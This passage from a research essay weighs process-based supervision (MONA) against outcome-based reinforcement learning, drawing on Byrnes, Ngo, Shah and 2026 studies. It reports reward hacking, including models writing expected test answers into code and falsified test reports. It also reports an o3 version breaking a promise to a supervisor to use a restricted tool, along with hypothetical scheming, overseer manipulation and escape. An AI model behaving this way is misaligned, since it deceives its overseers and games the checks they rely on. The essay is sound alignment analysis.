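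AI development since 2023 has moved closer to what Byrnes assumed but still doesn't match it. A later review posted under *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* suggests that RL may have seemed less important when Karnofsky wrote than it did after the success of o1 and o3, two OpenAI models that owe much of their reasoning ability to RL. But those models are still first trained to imitate text, and they don't keep learning from reward as they work. The updates Byrnes marked in his post in 2025 concern only the name MONA and don't change the argument about goals.

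### Ngo's case against myopic training

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that training an AI myopically need not make it think myopically. Part of his case is mathematical. Let $M(s,a)$ be the overseer's approval of action $a$ in state $s$, and let $s'$ be the state that follows. Now define an ordinary reward as

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

where $\gamma$ again sets how heavily later scores count. Ordinary RL looks for the long-run value $Q$ of each action, which satisfies

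$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Substituting $M$ for $Q$ makes the two sides equal. If training succeeds completely, an AI trained on $R$ with full foresight therefore ranks actions exactly as an AI trained myopically on $M$ does. Any kind of thinking that earns high scores under one regime, including long-term planning, also earns them under the other.

The equivalence assumes that the AI can't tamper with its training. It also uses a reward that already includes the overseer's approval, so it doesn't show that ordinary RL on profits is as safe as training on approval.

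Ngo also doubted that basing rewards on an overseer's approval prevents manipulation. Suppose an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda in favour of AI in later paragraphs. A capable overseer judges the opening by predicting what will follow. The propaganda in her prediction influences her, so she likes the opening slightly more. An overseer who can't predict in such detail avoids this problem, but Ngo thought she also couldn't train the AI to carry out plans that depend on details.

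Shah, who later became the senior author of *MONA*, agreed at the time that myopic training probably doesn't produce myopic thinking, and said he didn't consider myopic thinking one of its main benefits. He valued the training because a small mistake in a reward can give a catastrophe high reward, while a small mistake in approval is unlikely to lead to a catastrophe being approved. He also said that developers who want an AI to surpass its overseer rely on how its training generalizes, and he didn't expect myopic training to generalize much better than ordinary RL. His view is very close to Byrnes's, though he thinks the method is worth having.

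In *MONA*, the DeepMind researchers cite Ngo when they admit that removing an incentive guarantees nothing. They note that if developers succeed in giving a model a "character", it may pursue hacks that its RL training never directly encouraged. They add that an AI trained to look only one step ahead can still act coherently over long periods, just as a language model trained to predict the next word can write a coherent paragraph.

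In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to care about what happens after a training episode ends. His argument also covers training that uses short episodes but aims to produce long-term optimization, which fairly describes MONA with its far-sighted approval.

### What RL has taught recent models

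Experiments on language models now offer some evidence about the goals that RL instils. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of o3 from different points in a training run that was meant to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. They tested for reward-seeking, which they define as how far the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores it. A reward-seeking model behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, so the researchers trained two copies of each version on different sets of thousands of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded a certain style of code while users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite, and the other set reversed the preferences. If each copy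 writes in the style it believes the grader rewards, the model is seeking reward.

The model's tendency to side with the grader rose over the training run, while comparisons that left the grader out changed relatively little. The clearest numbers come from an honesty test in the accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time after documents taught it that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time after they taught it that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

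These results support Byrnes's general claim that RL can instil an aim that fits the scores but isn't what the developers want. They come closest to a possibility he raised with Karnofsky, that an AI might generalize from its rewards to wanting reward by any means necessary, and then see escape as one of those means. But wanting to please a grader is very different from caring how a company fares in five years. The measure also doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other aim. Højmark and colleagues did not test a model whose training rewards ignored outcomes. Such a model would still have an auditor to please, and their results can't show whether process-based supervision would have slowed the trend.

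Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model in which enough variety lets reward-seeking take over even if it starts out very rare. If this holds for real systems, it is a problem for process-based supervision, because an AI that works on many different projects is audited in all of them, so seeking the auditor's approval could work everywhere. Measuring these pressures under both process-based and outcome-based scoring would test Karnofsky's reply far more directly than anything in the original exchange.

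### Shaping motives directly

Byrnes describes two schools of thought about misgeneralized goals. One tries to predict which concepts an AI will learn, in what order, and how closely each will track its reward, so that developers can avoid proxies the AI might learn in place of the intended goal. He doesn't think this approach is certain to fail, but he considers that a low bar and finds the reasoning too speculative to justify strong trust.

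Byrnes prefers to intervene directly on the AI's motivations, which Karnofsky calls internals-based training, so that the AI wants to stay in its box. He is pursuing two versions of this for actor-critic systems. One involves working out how human social instincts operate and building something similar into AI. He thinks those instincts include a rudimentary way for the brain to read its own internal state, much as researchers hope to read an AI's.

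As far as Byrnes can tell, process-based supervision makes neither version easier or more likely to succeed. It changes which proposals earn a high score, but he wants to change what the AI is trying to achieve when it writes them. He makes the same complaint about a more familiar safeguard, in which developers give an AI fake chances to seize power and penalize it for taking them. That safeguard might work if the AI learned to dislike such schemes and not just getting caught, but then process-based supervision would not be what made the AI safe.

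Byrnes says he is open to persuasion, and there is a case for combining process-based supervision with carefully shaped motives. An AI with such motives would probably still go through further training. If that training scored results, it would reward every undetected lie that improved them. Process-based supervision would at least not weaken the good motives in that way.

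## Whether an AI trained this way could do useful work

Byrnes mainly objects that process-based supervision would make a powerful AI close to useless. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, he imagines two companies. The head of Team A insists on process-based supervision, while the head of Team B lets the engineers do whatever makes the AI most powerful. Byrnes expects the alignment tax, which is the gap in capability between the two AIs, to be very large and perhaps infinite, in which case Team A's AI couldn't do anything significant. He expects this only as AI gets close to being transformative. He thought the tax might be zero or even negative for the systems of 2023, because they weren't much good at figuring things out or learning from their mistakes. Two years later, in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, he still ruled out MONA mainly "for capabilities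 reasons" and referred readers to the 2023 argument.

Here Byrnes assumes that the method works as intended and the AI picks up no unintended goals. This is generous to the method, since he expects the AI to pick some up. The assumption also affects how his complaints about safety and usefulness fit together, because an AI that had come to care whether its company thrives would be more dangerous but would also work to make it thrive. To that extent, the two complaints can't both fully apply to the same AI.

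### An AI with no interest in what happens next

Managers often get useful work out of employees who don't care about the company, partly by making them explain each step. Byrnes says that working this way would be annoying but probably doable, but that an AI trained with process-based supervision would differ from such an employee. Even a bored employee knows that she will see her boss next week, that a performance review is coming, and that someone may answer her email and make more work for her.

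Byrnes imagines someone writing an email who believes that the world will end just before the email goes out. The writer expects to stand at the gates of heaven while the boss reads the email, decides whether sending it would have been right for the project at that point, and assigns the writer to heaven or hell accordingly. The writer presses Send, and the world doesn't end. The writer is mildly surprised but believes the same thing about the next email, and the one after that.

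An AI that cares only about its next audit score doesn't even care whether the emails it writes reach their recipients. Consequences matter to it only if the auditor might foresee them. It will be polite to a supplier if the auditor would realise that a rude email could lose that supplier. But if the AI knows that the supplier ignores long emails and the auditor doesn't, it has no reason to keep the email short.

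An AI trained this way could still carry out a long plan, because the overseer does the forecasting. Byrnes's objection is about what the overseer can't foresee.

### Finding the useful step among a million

An AI designing an aeroplane might propose emailing the bolt supplier to ask what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent idea, but the auditor would need to understand the design so far, and a good deal of aerospace engineering and metallurgy, to know that. Unlike the AI, she hasn't been working on the project throughout. Byrnes expects the project to go much worse than if she had run it herself, unless she redoes a large part of the work up to that point for each audit.

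Byrnes says that the audit must also be able, in principle, to pick the email out of 1,000 or 1,000,000 similar-looking proposals as the only one that advances the project, so checking that it is reasonable isn't enough. An employee who wanted the aeroplane to fly would do most of this selection herself before showing her boss anything, but this AI selects only for what will look good.

A hypothetical example shows how demanding this is. Suppose only one of 1,000 proposals is useful, and the auditor always recognises it but mistakes 1% of the useless ones for useful. About ten useless proposals then look as good as the useful one, so an AI that chooses only by how proposals look to the auditor has roughly a one in eleven chance of picking correctly. If only one of a million proposals is useful, the chance falls to about one in 10,000, even though the auditor is still right 99% of the time.

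The calculation treats the AI's choice among proposals that look good as random, which is probably too pessimistic for a language model. A model that has learned from human engineers' writing tends at first to propose what engineers propose, and the easiest way to find a step that looks useful is often to find one that is useful. Byrnes warns that his conclusions depend on the brain-like design he expects and may not carry over to language models. But the more heavily training optimises for the audit score, the less reliable the model's habits from human writing become.

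Shah's reply concerns mistakes the overseer can notice later. Suppose an AI is booking a restaurant table and the overseer carelessly approves a click on "Menu". She can see the history, so she should approve going back at the next step, and then clicking "Book". Shah expects an agent trained this way to be somewhat inefficient but not useless, and takes no position on how it would compare with one trained on outcomes. His reply works well for websites but less well for the aeroplane, where a supplier may politely answer a pointless email and nobody learns that it was pointless.

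Another participant in the discussion of *MONA* proposed using debate to give the auditor more context. Two AI debaters would argue over which of two next steps was better until a human rater was convinced. One debater might point out that a step sounds insightful but only rephrases something from much earlier in the AI's reasoning. The proposal depends on the debaters not being able to mislead the rater easily. The participant thought this was a fairly safe assumption for AIs that aren't yet superhuman and whose reasoning isn't extremely long. Debate addresses the context problem more directly than Shah's example does, but nobody in the exchange had tested it on a long project.

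### Why an overseer can train an AI to surpass her

The general reply to Byrnes is that judging a plan is easier than making one. A person may recognise a step as good even if she couldn't have thought of it herself. An AI trained on her approval can therefore outperform her, which can't be expected of an AI trained to imitate her.

*MONA* includes a short proof. Let $V_\pi(s)$ be the total score an expert can expect from situation $s$ if she works in her usual way, $\pi$. For each possible action $a$, let the approval reward be the score she would expect if she took over in the situation $s'$ that follows. The AI then chooses

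$$a=\operatorname{argmax}_{a}\left(r^I(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\left[V_\pi(s')\right]\right)$$

where $r^I$ is again the immediate score. The expert's usual action is one of the options, so the AI's choice is at least as good by this measure. Repeating the argument at every step gives

$$V_{\text{MONA}}(s)\geq V_\pi(s)$$

Suppose an engineer's usual next move on a lidar project would lead to a result worth 60 points. Another move, which she wouldn't have thought of, would let her reach 70. A third would lead to 90 if an AI that knew how to follow it up continued the project, but only 40 if the engineer did. An AI that imitates her gets 60. One trained with MONA takes the second move, and one trained with ordinary RL looks for the third.

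The proof shows that approval doesn't limit an AI to its overseer's level. It doesn't answer the aeroplane example, because it assumes that the expert's forecasts are correct for every action, including actions she would never take. If she wrongly values a useless email at 75, the AI will send it. Byrnes's argument is about how often this happens when there are very many actions to misjudge.

### Information only the AI knows it needs

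Byrnes makes a separate argument about steps meant to gather information. In his example, the AI reports that it is unsure how to calculate the legal intensity limit for certain laser pulses, and proposes to buy the official American laser safety standard for $225. The auditor can't tell whether the AI is really unsure. The AI may already know the answer from other reading and be claiming ignorance because the request sounds conscientious.

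The auditor could ask whether she or her AI assistants would be unsure, but their knowledge is a poor guide to the AI's. The AI can draw on the whole history of the project, while the auditor has more time for this one step and a lifetime of human experience. Either may also have had an insight that the other missed. Tools for reading the AI's internal state could show whether it is unsure, but Byrnes assumes that developers don't have them. He argues that developers can at most get an AI that asks for information when asking looks sensible, which may not be when the answer would help.

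Outcome-based training avoids this difficulty without anyone having to know what the AI knows. The later score reinforces buying the standard if it leads to a better design, but not if the AI already knew the answer and the purchase only wasted money. Myopic training deliberately prevents later results from reinforcing earlier actions, because they could also reinforce an undetected theft.

This seems to be the hardest to remove of the drawbacks Byrnes identifies, and the replies to him hardly address it. Developers could reduce it somewhat by putting the laser standard in the AI's stored library before the project starts, or by approving any reasonable document that costs less than a few hundred dollars. But the library can't include results from experiments nobody has run, and a laboratory can't afford to approve every experiment that sounds useful. Choosing well among experiments is a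 large part of research, which is one of the main things people want powerful AI to do.

### Moves no human would approve

Byrnes's last example is from the 2016 Go match between Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and DeepMind's AlphaGo. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An auditor asked about it beforehand would have scored it badly. Byrnes concludes that process-based supervision rules out good actions whose reasons people can't follow. He thinks thorough audits with AI assistance would reduce this loss but not eliminate it.

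The DeepMind researchers concede in *MONA* that their method would make move 37 "difficult, if not impossible". They hope explanations can recover some of the loss, since an AI could invent a new strategy and then tell people why it should work. It could also use strategies that people understand but are too slow to carry out. However, explanations also give the AI another way to oversell a single step.

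The researchers also defend giving up the remaining strategies, the ones nobody understands. Move 37 was safe to reward because the rules of Go define winning perfectly. In most real work the score is imperfect, so an AI that gets a high score by a strategy nobody understands may have found something brilliant or a flaw in the scoring, and people can't always tell which. In the lidar example, the move worth 90 points could be a better sensor or a falsified test report. Byrnes half agrees, remarking that losing such moves may be "what we want", but he still counts the loss as a tax. Both sides agree that something is lost, but they disagree about whether what remains is enough to do important work.

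### How much of the outcome to let in

Developers can choose how large a tax to pay. The DeepMind researchers' list of ways to construct approval has six entries, with the safest roughly first:

1. She imagines finishing the task herself, and approves an action if it would help her do so.
2. She predicts how useful the action will be if the AI carries on, without seeing what it does next.
3. She passes the question to a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market.
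4. She finishes the task herself in a realistic simulator and bases her approval on the result.
5. She has the AI finish the task in the simulator.
6. She lets the whole task play out in the real world and rewards the result, which is ordinary RL.

The researchers expect the second option to be right in many cases, and used it in their main language-model experiments. The first option is safer but rejects any plan the overseer couldn't complete herself. The fifth loses most of the protection, although the AI still has no incentive to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks.

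The drawbacks Byrnes describes get smaller further down the list. A good enough simulator of aircraft design would show that the tempering temperature mattered, even if no auditor understood why. But it would reward a hidden flaw in the test procedure in the same way. The researchers left finding the best compromise in a realistic setting to later work.

The length of a step involves a similar choice. A step might naturally be one turn of a conversation or one request to a website. Longer steps, or training that adds up the immediate scores of several steps before using the overseer's forecast, generally make the AI more capable and leave more room for hacks, but there are exceptions. In a small decision problem the researchers constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to find the best path and scores 91, while one that looks two steps ahead scores −91.

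Step length also affects how much work supervision takes. In the discussion of *MONA*, a commenter imagined an AI learning to use a computer through a trillion tiny actions of about ten tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), with AI judges using 10,000 tokens on every action. Judging would take a thousand times as much text as acting. Shah recommended much larger steps of perhaps a hundred such actions, which would reduce the ratio to ten if the amount of judging per step stayed the same. He also thought that an AI this weak needed only an ordinary human overseer, or perhaps a language model, rather than debate.

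### How well imperfect approval works

The DeepMind researchers tested how good the overseer's forecasts need to be by adding increasing amounts of random noise to the perfect approval used in their main gridworld experiment. The agent behaved well more consistently when the forecasts were better. Even with a lot of noise, the researchers could find a setting in which the agent solved the task well without hacking.

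This is encouraging, but the noisier the approval was, the more future steps training had to take into account for the agent to perform well. Looking further ahead also lets an agent discover hacks, so tolerating noise reduced the safety margin. And random errors are less dangerous than the systematic ones Byrnes has in mind. An auditor who doesn't understand metallurgy, for example, makes the same mistake every time, and an AI can learn to exploit it.

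The approval in the language-model experiments was also crude, but MONA improved the model's real performance. When a commenter asked whether letting the overseer choose the actions would work as well, the researchers pointed to this improvement. If the overseer and agent start as the same model, any improvement over that model suggests that training on approval has added something.

They qualified this in two ways. In the programming task, only the agent was told to be a bad programmer, so the overseer was the stronger of the two. The scores also included feedback that didn't depend on an AI's judgment, such as whether the code passed its tests and whether the loan decision was correct. The second qualification matters for Byrnes's argument because his auditors never see any results. The experiments show that an AI can learn useful behaviour when training doesn't pass results back to earlier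 steps, but not that it can learn without results.

Heath's low success rate with learned approval is the nearest thing to evidence on the other side. He suggests that, besides the short training, one cause may be that his simple models gave too weak a signal to teach any coherent behaviour, good or bad.

### How developers train agents now

The DeepMind researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because those systems did limited harm when they went wrong and developers could usually notice a hack and correct the reward. They recommended better monitoring first, except when developers can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. They warned that training against a weak monitor is like treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the failures that survive are the ones the monitor can't detect.

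Published accounts from 2026 describe agents trained mainly on outcomes. The developers' report on *GLM-5* (2026), a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes RL on more than 10,000 real software engineering environments in which a program can verify success, along with command-line and search tasks. According to *ProCredit* (2026), developers commonly have an agent attempt the same task several times, score each attempt by its final result, and compare the scores. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that developers train research and coding agents end to end over many turns, and that reward hacking is "the common failure".

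Developers do add scores for individual steps, but usually as a supplement. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) explains why they want them: a single score at the end of a long task gives the same credit to useful steps and useless ones. In the training of *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a scientific model, one program decides whether the task is solved and another penalises particular messages for faults such as invalid or repeated tool calls. Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model, has a component that divides work among sub-agents. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives its reward as

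$$r = r_{\text{perf}}+\lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}$$

The first term measures the outcome of the task. The others give reward for real gains in speed from working in parallel and for sub-agents finishing their jobs. The developers gradually reduce $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero, so by the end of training only the outcome counts. This is almost the reverse of MONA, which keeps the judgment of each step and discards the later results.

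No developer reports using MONA in these accounts, and none appears to have announced it elsewhere. The accounts come mostly from developers of openly released models, so they provide little information about the exact mix of training signals at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. When a commenter asked why companies hadn't adopted the method if it worked, Shah declined to speculate publicly about his employer's industry, but said that companies overlook plenty of good ideas and that there was too little serious reward hacking at the time to make the method worthwhile.

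That second reason has weakened. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes AIs that "routinely" take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test answers into their code or training on the test set. But some of these hacks take only one step, so an increase in reward hacking isn't necessarily a reason to adopt MONA.

Developers also have ordinary reasons to prefer supervising outcomes. Running a test suite takes much less work than judging every step of a long project. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero without a learned reward model because it found that such a model may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training. An AI that stands in for Byrnes's auditors would be a learned reward model too. Outcome checks can also go wrong. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports tasks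 that no agent appeared to solve because the reference solution and the checking program shared a mistake that made the checker reject every correct answer.

The popularity of outcome training is weak evidence for Byrnes's claim. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents trained with RL on outcomes solved more tasks than the models they started from, even when both had many attempts at each task. The result held across several training algorithms and kinds of model. This is good evidence that agents learn something from outcome training, but the paper did not compare them with models trained on approval.

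*ProCredit* reports a more directly relevant result. When training gave less weight to an agent's later progress, the agent made shorter attempts and solved fewer hard tasks at all three scales tested. This suggests that short-sighted training by itself hurts performance. However, MONA adds an overseer's forecast to make up for the short-sightedness, and *ProCredit* had no such forecast.

A direct test would train copies of one model on the same long projects, some on results and others only on approval given in advance, and count how many projects each completes. A commenter asked the DeepMind researchers for a similar test on tasks they hadn't chosen for being easy to hack. The researchers wanted to see this too. They had tried more realistic settings at the start of the project but struggled to get even ordinary multi-step RL working on language models. They expected it to be easier by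 2025, but the core team had moved on to other work.
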